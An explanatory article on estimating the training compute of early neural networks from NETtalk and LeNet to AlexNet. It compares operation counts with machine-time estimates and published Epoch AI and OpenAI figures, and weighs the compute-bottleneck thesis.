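# Training compute of neural networks from NETtalk and LeNet to AlexNet

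## What is being measured, and why it matters

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple processing units. Each link between two units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. To train a network, a computer works through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match those answers. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. It grew enormously between the mid-1980s, when researchers learned how to train networks with several layers, and 2012, when a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement in results came from the extra arithmetic.

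### The three networks

NETtalk, described in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), converts English text into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, choosing one for each letter. The same letter can have different sounds, such as the "a" in "gave" and "have", so the network chose each phoneme using the letter itself and the three letters on either side. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 common words, got 98% of phonemes right on those words and 77% on a 20,012-word pocket dictionary before any further training. The window was limited to seven letters partly because of the hardware. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that they were "limited by our computational resources" to small networks, and one of this size could finish training in a few days.

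LeNet is a family of networks for recognising handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and his co-workers at the telephone company AT&T developed over about a decade. LeNet-1, from 1989, had only about 2,600 adjustable weights. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described its successor LeNet-5, which banks used for reading millions of cheques. Both are convolutional networks. Each unit in the first layer of LeNet-5 takes its input from a patch of the image five pixels square. The units are arranged in sheets. Those in the same sheet cover different patches but share one set of 25 weights, so the sheet detects the same feature, such as the end of a pen stroke, anywhere on the image. Other layers average small blocks of units, so that the feature's exact position matters less. Because units share weights, LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections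 but only 60,000 adjustable weights.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The three researchers trained it at the University of Toronto on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs. Like LeNet-5, it is convolutional. It has five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Training took five to six days on two GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

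### What training does, and how to count it

All three networks learned by backpropagation, which processes one example or a few at a time. In the forward pass, the computer calculates the output of every unit, layer by layer. Unit *i* of NETtalk computes a weighted sum of its inputs, Eᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the output of unit *j* in the layer below and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. An S-shaped function then converts this sum to a value between 0 and 1. At the top layer, the computer compares the outputs with the correct ones and adds up the squared differences to get the error C.

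The backward pass starts at the output layer and works back through the network. For each weight, it computes how much C would change if that weight rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂C/∂wᵢⱼ. The weight update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ − ε ∂C/∂wᵢⱼ, where the learning rate ε sets the size of the step. NETtalk's weights changed after every word. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes many. LeNet-5 was trained for 20 epochs and AlexNet for about 90.

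The cost of all this is easy to count because it hardly depends on what the examples contain. A badly written 7 takes as much arithmetic as a neat one. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each connection costs two FLOP, since the computer multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. In the backward pass it uses each connection twice, once to carry the error signal down to the layer below and once to find the gradient for the connection's own weight, so that pass costs about four. OpenAI, in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, accordingly multiplied the additions and multiplications of one forward pass by three to cover both passes. The rule of thumb is

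training compute ≈ 6 × connections × training examples × epochs.

The formula counts connections rather than free weights, because the computer has to multiply by a shared weight again at every position where it is used. LeNet-5, for example, has 60,000 free weights but 345,308 connections to compute for each image. NETtalk is a small exception. Sejnowski and Rosenberg sent back an error signal only where an output missed its target by more than 0.1, so the formula probably overstates the work late in training, when most outputs were right.

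FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. A computer that runs at a billion FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs a trillion FLOP. One a tenth as fast takes ten thousand seconds to perform the same trillion and produces the same trained network, apart from rounding differences. For this reason, OpenAI argued for tracking the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of the largest data centre. Its unit, the petaflop/s-day, is the number of operations performed in a day at a million billion FLOP/s, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. A slower machine can make up for its speed by running longer, but the training time can become impractical. LeCun and colleagues wrote that in 1989 a recogniser as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training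 and more data than they had, and "was therefore not even considered".

By convention, the count covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which came with a dataset of over 120 systems, gives a practical reason: researchers seldom report the compute used for attempts that did not lead directly to the finished network. The count therefore leaves out trials like those Sejnowski and Rosenberg ran for NETtalk, with zero to 120 hidden units, windows of three to eleven letters, and one or two hidden layers. A slow machine limits both the number of such trials and the size of the final run, but the usual figures reflect only the limit on the final run.

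### The compute-bottleneck thesis

Epoch AI and OpenAI both name algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of progress in machine learning. Compute gets the most attention partly because it is the easiest to measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022), the paper behind Epoch AI's dataset, calls it a "quantifiable proxy" for progress. That is a modest claim, since a proxy can rise alongside progress without causing it.

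The bolder compute-bottleneck thesis holds that lack of computing power was the main thing holding AI research back, which implies that ideas researchers already had would have worked much earlier on faster machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, set out an early version in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec 1976). His best-known statement of it, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), says that AI research "marked time" for thirty years. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the machines that AI programs ran on stayed at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. They stayed there because AI programs ran on cheaper and cheaper machines, which cancelled out the falling price of computing. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a chapter summary from the same period, traces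 this decline from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s.

Moravec's evidence included programs for reading printed text. Good ones that relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters appeared at the end of the 1980s, on machines running at about 10 MIPS. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed on machines faster than 100 MIPS. This sequence fits the thesis, but LeCun and colleagues, writing at the same time about the same kind of problem, credited three developments: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and learning techniques that could use both.

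When Moravec started out, the orthodox view was that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. His own adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held this view. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembers the joking estimate of what was missing as two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), his notes on Moravec's 1976 essay, McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. His sharper objection was that a slow computer can do the same work as a fast one if given more time. He calculated from Moravec's own estimates that a brute-force program would need about 160,000 seconds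 to process one large image fully, or 32,000 seconds (under nine hours) on the newer KL-10 computer, so if such a program existed, somebody could run it and wait for the result.

McCarthy's challenge, to give the old method the compute and see what happens, is still a fair test of the thesis. The thesis has also lasted. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie recalls designing elaborate network architectures at Oxford until early 2021, when a simpler system with far more compute overtook them. He calls the thesis the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's essay.

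Neural networks suit the test better than most other areas of AI because their learning method changed so little. David Rumelhart and others popularized backpropagation in 1986, and AlexNet learned by the same procedure. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their network as a descendant of the multilayer networks of the 1980s, which they say disappointed for lack of "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". With the core algorithm roughly constant, compute is one of the few things that clearly changed.

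Compute was not the only thing that changed between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. The number of training images also grew, from 60,000 to 1.2 million. AlexNet replaced the S-shaped activation function with a simpler one, f(x) = max(0, x). In a smaller experiment, a four-layer network with the simpler function reached a 25% training error in a sixth of the epochs it needed with the S-shaped one. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks without this change. They also relied on dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. The new function saves compute, so its effect is hard to separate from that of faster hardware, but it is not obvious that more compute could have replaced dropout.

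### The difference in performance

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues reported that LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of 10,000 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits they had assembled from the writing of Census Bureau employees and high-school students. When they added 540,000 artificially distorted copies to the training images, the error fell to 0.8%, or 82 digits. A plain linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, misread 12%. One variant of the support vector machine, a method that separates classes by the widest possible margin, also reached 0.8%, but it needed far more computation per digit.

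The usual measure on ImageNet is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five that the network rates most probable. In the 2012 contest, a variant of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

| Network | Task | Training set | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | Letters to speech sounds | 1,000 common words | 18,629 | 95% correct on the training words |
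| LeNet-5 (1998) | Digits, 10 classes | 60,000 images | 60,000 | 0.95% error on new images |
| AlexNet (2012) | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million images | 60 million | 15.3% top-5 error on new images (contest variant) |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Random guessing would get 90% of the digits wrong, and 99.5% of the photographs even with five guesses each. LeNet-5 takes a digit as 1,024 pixel values, while AlexNet takes a photograph as 150,528. So the claim that more compute would have let the old networks match the new ones can mean two different things.

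It can mean that the methods of 1989 or 1998 would have succeeded at classifying photographs with the compute of 2012. This is hard to test with nothing else changed, because the necessary labelled photographs did not exist then. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until shortly before their work, labelled image sets held tens of thousands of pictures. A fair trial has to give the old methods the new data too, so it tests compute and data together.

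It can also mean that the old networks would have done their own jobs better with more compute. Here there was less to gain, at least on digits, where by 2012 the best error rate on MNIST was below 0.3%. The gain also depends on what the extra compute is used for. More epochs would have done little for LeNet-5, whose test error levelled off after about ten of its twenty passes through the training images while its training error kept falling. Size helped some designs more than others. LeNet-5 had about three and a half times as many connections as LeNet-1, and its error was 0.95% compared with 1.7%. But when LeCun and colleagues enlarged an ordinary network without shared weights, from hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to layers of 1,000 and 150, the error fell only from 3.05% to 2.95%. Widening NETtalk's window from seven letters to eleven raised the share of phonemes it got right on its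 training words from 95% to 97.5%.

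## Estimating the compute of a single training run

The NETtalk, LeNet and AlexNet papers do not report how many operations training took. Other researchers estimated the totals years later from details in the papers, using two methods. An operation count adds up the arithmetic needed to train the network. A machine-time estimate multiplies the computer's speed by the time it ran. OpenAI used both in 2018. Epoch AI explains both in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, and prefers counting operations wherever a paper gives enough detail.

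The two methods should give the same answer, since they measure the same work. For AlexNet, they agree to within a few per cent. For a digit-reading network from 1989, the total in Epoch AI's database is 23 times the operation count, which is enough to distort any comparison between networks of that period.

### Counting operations

To use the formula 6 × connections × training examples × epochs, an estimator mostly has to count the connections layer by layer, because papers usually state the numbers of training examples and epochs. If each of N units feeds each of M units in the next layer, there are N × M connections. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a K × K patch on each of C sheets in the layer below, so it has K² × C connections. A layer with D sheets of H × W units therefore has K² × C × D × H × W connections. Most units also have a bias, an adjustable constant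 added to the weighted sum, which counts as one more connection.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues) gives the size of every layer of LeNet-1, which makes the network a good worked example. The input is a 28 × 28 pixel image. Each unit in the first layer covers a 5 × 5 pixel patch, which fits in 24 positions along each side of the image, so each of the layer's four sheets has 24 × 24 units. With 25 weights and a bias per unit, the layer has 59,904 connections, which share only 104 free weights. In the second convolutional layer, eight of the twelve sheets each take patches from two sheets in the layer below, and the other four each take patches from one.

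| Layer of LeNet-1 | Units | Connections per unit | Connections | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 2,304 | 26 | 59,904 | 104 |
| First averaging | 576 | 5 | 2,880 | 8 |
| Second convolutional | 768 | 26 or 51 | 32,768 | 512 |
| Second averaging | 192 | 5 | 960 | 24 |
| Output | 10 | 193 | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| Total | 3,850 | | 98,442 | 2,578 |

Both totals match those in the paper. At six FLOP per connection, one image takes about 591,000 FLOP. Training ran for 30 epochs on 9,840 images, so the run took about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting free weights instead of connections would make the estimate 38 times too low.

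The factor of six assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains when this ratio doesn't hold. In the first layer, the two passes take the same amount of compute, because the computer has to calculate the weight gradients but doesn't have to send an error signal to a layer below.

The weight update can instead raise the ratio of backward to forward compute. It takes one multiplication and one addition per free weight. This is negligible in a convolutional layer, which has few free weights, or when the computer processes many examples before each update. But in a layer without shared weights, updating after every example takes as much compute as another forward pass, which raises the ratio from two to three.

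For LeNet-1, which has 61% of its connections in the first layer, allowing for this reduces the compute per image from 591,000 FLOP to about 471,000, so the formula overstates it by about a quarter. The formula also leaves out the S-shaped function that each unit applies to its sum, but the network has only 3,850 units, compared with 98,442 connections. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing networks whose compute differs by factors of thousands.

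The same procedure works for LeNet-5. With 345,308 connections, one forward and backward pass on an image requires 2.07 million FLOP. Twenty epochs of 60,000 images make 1.2 million such passes, for a total of 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2.8 × 10¹² is 13% higher, which would correspond to about 389,000 connections. The difference probably comes from how the estimators treated individual layers.

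### Estimating from machine time

A machine-time estimate requires no knowledge of the network's structure. The formula is

training compute ≈ number of machines × peak FLOP/s × training time in seconds × utilisation.

Papers often report the first and third of these. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. For the GPUs researchers used in 2012, Epoch AI gives an average peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 198 billion with 64-bit numbers, an eightfold difference. Many papers don't state the number format, so the estimator has to guess it from the year and the kind of institution. Before 2019, 32 bits is usually a safe guess.

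Utilisation is harder to estimate. No program uses a chip's full capacity, because numbers have to travel between memory and the arithmetic units, and memory has not sped up as fast as arithmetic. When several chips share a job, they also have to exchange results. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75% for convolutional networks on a single GPU, and it recommends assuming 40% for most networks and 30% for large language models. For projects that make little effort to optimise their code, it cites an estimate of 10%. Based on its own experience, OpenAI assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

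Of the four networks considered here, AlexNet is the only one for which a published source works out both estimates. It was trained on two GTX 580 GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. At peak speed for five and a half days, the middle of the reported range, they would have performed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 33% utilisation, the total is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's operation count starts from 0.75 billion connections. At six FLOP per connection, each image takes 4.5 billion FLOP, and 90 epochs of 1.2 million images make 108 million presentations. These rounded inputs give 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably because it used unrounded inputs, and Epoch AI lists the same number. Dropout makes almost no difference to the count, because the usual implementation multiplies the outputs of switched-off units by zero and still does the rest of the arithmetic.

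Mixing figures and formulas from different sources can easily cause a twofold error, because sources differ on whether a multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition together) counts as one operation or two. OpenAI labels the 0.75 billion as FLOP, although it is a number of multiply-adds, and then doubles it in the next step. Some software tools that measure computation count a multiply-add as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds.

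The two AlexNet figures are close partly by luck. The operation count implies a utilisation of 31%, and OpenAI happened to assume 33%. Any value in the range that Epoch AI measured would have been defensible, and 75% would have given 1.1 × 10¹⁸. But the two methods also roughly agree for other systems. OpenAI estimated four others both ways, and the results differ by between 11% and 47%. For one of these, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50%. With its usual 33%, the machine-time estimate would have been only a little over half the operation count. Epoch AI also compared the methods for a few models and found that they never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

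OpenAI's five systems all ran on GPUs in 2012 or later, so they are good evidence about modern training, where large networks make heavy use of the chips, but poor evidence about training a small network on a 1980s workstation.

### NETtalk

Epoch AI lists 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for NETtalk, both for the network trained on a transcript of a child's speech and for the one trained on dictionary words. One can check this figure by calculating how many letters the network would have processed with that much compute and seeing whether the result is consistent with the paper.

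NETtalk had 18,320 connections, with 203 × 80 between the input and hidden units and 80 × 26 between the hidden and output units. The published total of 18,629 also includes 309 thresholds, which act as biases. There is one for each unit, including the input units, which do not need them. At six FLOP per weight, training on one letter takes about 112,000 FLOP, so 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP corresponds to 250,000 letters.

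Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the speech version on 1,024 words for 50 epochs, or 51,200 words in total. At 250,000 letters, that is 4.9 letters per word, which is reasonable for English text. A first-grader's words are probably shorter, but the transcript also had a boundary symbol between words, which passed through the network's window like a letter. For the 1,000 common dictionary words, the paper reports results after 55 epochs. At five letters per word, that is 275,000 letters, about 10% more than for the speech version.

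The paper also reports a processing speed, which gives a check on the training time. Training ran on a VAX 11/780, a 1970s minicomputer with extra hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which processed about two letters per second for a network with 10,000 weights. The work per letter is proportional to the number of weights, so NETtalk would have processed a little over one letter per second and taken 2.7 days for 250,000 letters. This fits the "few days" that Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported.

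This is a kind of machine-time estimate, but it is much more reliable than usual because it starts from a measured speed and doesn't require guessing the peak speed or utilisation. The VAX did about 120,000 FLOP/s of useful work.

The figure is sound for the run that Epoch AI had in mind, though the formula probably overstates the arithmetic somewhat. Nearly nine-tenths of NETtalk's connections are in the first layer, where the backward pass takes less computation. Accounting for that, and for a weight update after every word, gives about 85,000 FLOP per letter instead of 112,000. The input is also mostly zeros, because each of the seven letter positions has 29 input units and only one of them is on at a time. A program that skipped the zeros would have needed only about a seventh of the connections for each letter, but estimators conventionally count them all.

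Which run to count is a larger uncertainty. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also took networks that had learned the 1,000 common words and trained them further on the full pocket dictionary of 20,012 words. One network, with two hidden layers of 80 units each and about 25,000 weights, went through the dictionary eleven times and ended at 91% correct. If the dictionary words averaged seven letters, the whole run, including the first 55 epochs on common words, took about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP and would have occupied the VAX for nearly four weeks. That is roughly ten times the database's figure of 2.8 × 10¹⁰, which is right for the best-known version of NETtalk. Epoch AI's rules include any earlier training that a network builds on, so both stages would count.

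### The 1989 zip-code network

Shortly before LeNet-1, LeCun and his co-workers at AT&T trained a related network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It had more free weights than LeNet-1 but fewer connections. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt it in 2022, reports 9,760 weights and about 64,000 multiply-adds per forward pass. The original training consisted of 23 passes through 7,291 images, or 167,693 image presentations, and took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation.

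The operation count is 64,000 × 6 × 167,693, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, about 23 times as much.

A counting error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Confusing multiply-adds with FLOP changes the total by a factor of two, and forgetting the backward pass changes it by a factor of three, so both mistakes together change it by only a factor of six. Counting would give 1.5 × 10¹² only if the network had about 1.5 million connections or trained for more than 500 epochs instead of 23.

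The learning procedure cannot explain the gap either. LeCun and his co-workers used a second-order method, which sets the size of each step using estimates of both the slope and the curvature of the error. Estimating the curvature takes roughly one extra backward pass. Doing this for every image would raise the compute from six FLOP per connection to about ten, which is less than double.

The figure of 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP looks like it came from multiplying the three-day training time by a speed for the workstation, perhaps scaled down by an assumed utilisation. Over three days, or 259,200 seconds, it implies an average of 5.8 million FLOP/s, whereas the operation count implies only about 250,000 FLOP/s.

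Like the zip-code network, LeNet-1 trained for about three days on a Sun workstation with a second-order method. Its workstation was a SPARCstation 1, a newer model than the zip-code network's SUN-4/260. Le Cun and colleagues ran LeNet-1 with SN2, a neural-network simulator by Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun, and Karpathy reports that the zip-code network ran on SN, an earlier simulator by the same two people. From the operation count, the SPARCstation averaged about 670,000 FLOP/s. If the zip-code network really took 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, the SUN-4/260 must have run nearly nine times as fast as the SPARCstation on much the same software. Using the operation count for both networks makes the SPARCstation 2.7 times as fast as the SUN-4/260, which is much more plausible.

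Karpathy's rerun shows that a machine-time estimate can be far too high when a network is small. His laptop's CPU finished the same training in about 90 seconds, a rate of about 700 million FLOP/s. He also tried an A100, a data-centre GPU with a peak of nearly 20 trillion FLOP/s, and the run took longer than on the laptop. He attributed this to the tiny size of the network and to the training procedure, which handles one image at a time and so gives the GPU little to do in parallel. Applying the standard 40% utilisation to the A100's training time would have given a total at least ten thousand times too high. A 1989 workstation could also run far below its peak.

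The operation count of 6.4 × 10¹⁰ is the better figure because all its inputs are known and it doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. By operation counts, training compute rose by a factor of 39 between the zip-code network and LeNet-5 nine years later, while by Epoch AI's numbers it less than doubled.

| Network | Connections | Presentations | Operation count (FLOP) | Machine-time estimate (FLOP) | Listed by Epoch AI (FLOP) |
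|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 18,629 | about 250,000 letters | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | none published | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zip-code network | 64,000 | 167,693 images | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | probably the listed figure | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| LeNet-5 | 345,308 | 1.2 million images | 2.5 × 10¹² | none published | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| AlexNet | 750 million | 108 million images | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

### How large the errors may be

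For systems from 2012 onwards, OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three, and in most cases it checked its figures with the people who had built the system. For older systems it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because computer designs varied more in the past and many papers left out details of the computing set-up. Where possible, it wrote programs that implemented the old networks and counted the operations directly.

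Epoch AI labels an entry "Confident" if the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the listed one, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of about 30. These are 90% intervals, so about one entry in ten should fall outside its range even if the labels are right. An estimate counts as Confident when the paper reports every input, or when the only guess is a utilisation that normally lies in a narrow range. MedBERT, a language model for medical records, trained for a week on one GPU and falls in the Likely class. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

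By these standards, the LeNet-5 estimate is easily Confident. The error in the published figure for the zip-code network is too large for a Likely entry and would be acceptable only for a Speculative one. The NETtalk estimate falls between these two. The arithmetic for the 1,000-word run is accurate to within a few tens of per cent, but the estimate changes by a factor of ten depending on which run is counted.

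Careful estimators also do not always agree about modern systems. For the 2014 translation network known as Seq2Seq, OpenAI calculated 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by counting operations and 8.1 × 10¹⁸ from machine time. Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10¹⁹, nearly eight times OpenAI's count. The gap is well outside the range OpenAI aimed for, even though its two methods agreed closely. Both methods share some inputs, such as the decision about what belongs to the training run, so comparing their results cannot reveal a mistake in those inputs.

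Random errors of a factor of three or ten in single entries have little effect on a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but errors in the same direction are more serious. If estimators assumed too high a utilisation for the machines of the 1980s, every compute estimate based on machine time from that decade would be too high, and averaging more of them would not help. Growth in training compute before 2012 would then look slower than it was.

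### What the figures leave out

A FLOP count does not account for the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI treats an operation on 16-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, and its database also counts the integer operations of some older models as FLOPs. This makes comparisons across decades less exact than they appear, because a low-precision operation takes fewer computing resources and may work just as well. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that they could add random errors averaging 0.25 to NETtalk's weights, whose average size was 0.8, with little effect on its performance. They concluded that about four bits per weight were enough to store what the network had learned, though training it may require more precision.

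The formula also omits any extra work that second-order methods do on curvature, because it counts only the forward and backward passes. If the method lets the network learn in fewer epochs, the estimate does include that saving, because it multiplies by the reported number of epochs. The counts for LeNet-1 and the zip-code network are therefore probably a little low. Le Cun and colleagues remarked that their network needed only 30 epochs, but they credited this more to the redundancy of real data, in which many examples resemble each other, than to the method. The paper on the zip-code network, as Karpathy quotes it, likewise says that no "tremendous increase in learning speed" was expected from the method.

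The largest omission from a single-run estimate is trial runs. Epoch AI recommends counting earlier training if the final network inherits its weights, but not counting discarded versions, because someone reproducing the result needs only the final design.

It is not always clear what counts as a single training run. In an experiment called *Neural Architecture Search*, a program tried 12,800 networks to find a good one, and OpenAI counted all of them in its compute total. If researchers had tried the same designs by hand, the usual convention would have been to count only the last.

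An estimate for a single training run leaves out the compute used to find the network's design. Le Cun and colleagues, for example, made LeNet-1 by starting from the zip-code network, which had about four times as many free weights, and cutting it down with Optimal Brain Damage, a technique that removes the weights that matter least to the error. Adding the zip-code network's 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP would raise LeNet-1's total by more than a third, before counting any of the pruning experiments in between.

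## How many orders of magnitude separated the old networks from AlexNet

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gap in training compute between AlexNet and older networks is almost nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous, and less than one for a language model from 2010. Most well-known networks of the 1980s and 1990s took four to nine orders of magnitude less compute to train than AlexNet, partly because many were small even for their time.

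### The networks from 1986 to 2012

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for fifteen networks. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of AlexNet's training compute to that network's. Doubling or halving an estimate changes this number by about 0.3, and a tenfold error changes it by 1.

| Network | Date | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
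| Backpropagation | October 1986 | Small demonstration problems | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 8.8 |
| NETtalk | June 1987 | Letters to speech sounds | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 |
| LeNet-1 | November 1989 | Handwritten digits | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 |
| Zip-code network | December 1989 | Handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10¹² | 5.5 |
| TD-Gammon | May 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 4.4 |
| System 11 | June 1996 | Finding faces in photographs | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 |
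| LSTM | November 1997 | Artificial sequences | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 4.2 |
| LeNet-5 | November 1998 | Handwritten digits | 2.8 × 10¹² | 5.2 |
| Neural language model | November 2000 | Predicting the next word | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 |
| Neural language model, news text | March 2003 | Predicting the next word | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 |
| Invariant CNN | June 2004 | Photographs of toys | 9.7 × 10¹¹ | 5.7 |
| Deep belief networks on GPUs | June 2009 | Learning features without labels | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 |
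| Recurrent language model | September 2010 | Predicting the next word | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| CNN committee | September 2011 | Handwritten digits | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0 |

TD-Gammon, from IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself. LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. A deep belief network learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data. A committee combines the answers of several networks, and its compute figure covers the training of all of them.

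The zip-code network's entry is probably too high. The operation count of 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP puts it 6.9 orders of magnitude below AlexNet instead of 5.5.

### The gap under different comparisons

AlexNet used about 17 million times as much training compute as NETtalk, or 7.2 orders of magnitude more. A 1990 reimplementation of NETtalk at Oregon State University took 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which gives almost the same gap. Counting NETtalk's longest training run on dictionary words, which took roughly 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, reduces the gap to 6.2 orders of magnitude.

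For convolutional networks, the natural comparison is LeNet-5, which used about 170,000 times less training compute than AlexNet, a gap of 5.2 orders of magnitude. But six of the 21 systems from the 1990s that Epoch AI has estimates for used more compute than LeNet-5. TD-Gammon used six times as much, six years earlier. LSTM, the largest, used eleven times as much, which was still about 15,000 times less than AlexNet, a gap of 4.2 orders. If the LSTM estimate is wrong, the next largest, a 1994 network for compressing text, gives a gap of 4.4 orders.

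Other famous networks were small too. The 1986 backpropagation network used slightly less compute than a perceptron, a much simpler learning machine, had used in 1960. System 11, a face detector from Carnegie Mellon University, used slightly less than NETtalk had nine years before. NETtalk, however, used more than any earlier system on the list.

The Invariant CNN, a convolutional network that researchers at New York University trained in 2004 to recognise toys, used about a third as much compute as LeNet-5, although computers had become much faster in the six years between them. So a network's training compute reflects how much its builders thought worth using on their problem, and is a poor guide to how much they could have used.

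The 21 estimates from the 1990s run from 5.3 × 10⁷ to 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. That spread of nearly six orders of magnitude is wider than the gap between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. The median is 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which is 6.4 orders below AlexNet. A writer can therefore accurately put the gap at four orders or at seven, depending on which 1990s network they choose.

AlexNet was not the largest system of its time either. Two months earlier, Google used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train a network on unlabelled images. Epoch AI also lists two language models from 2007 above AlexNet, KN-LM at 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and SB-LM at 1.4 × 10¹⁸. These two models are large tables of how often short sequences of words occur, not neural networks. Building them is mostly counting and sorting, so their FLOP figures are only rough equivalents.

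### How close the early language models came

The neural language model of 2000 is only 1.9 orders of magnitude below AlexNet, a factor of 75. No other neural network on the list from before 2010 comes as close. This one entry makes the gap look much smaller, so it is worth checking.

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent trained a network to predict each word of a text from the words before it. Their larger experiment ran for about ten epochs on 32 million words from the French version of Canada's parliamentary proceedings. The output layer had 30,959 units, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each took input from 120 hidden units, which makes 3.7 million connections in that layer alone. The usual six FLOP per connection for each training word gives a total of about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure.

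But Bengio and colleagues could avoid most of this arithmetic by using a simpler model, based on counts of three-word sequences, to pick a short list of likely next words for each context. The network then calculated scores only for those words. With a list of 1,000 words, the total would have been about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the gap to AlexNet about three orders of magnitude instead of two.

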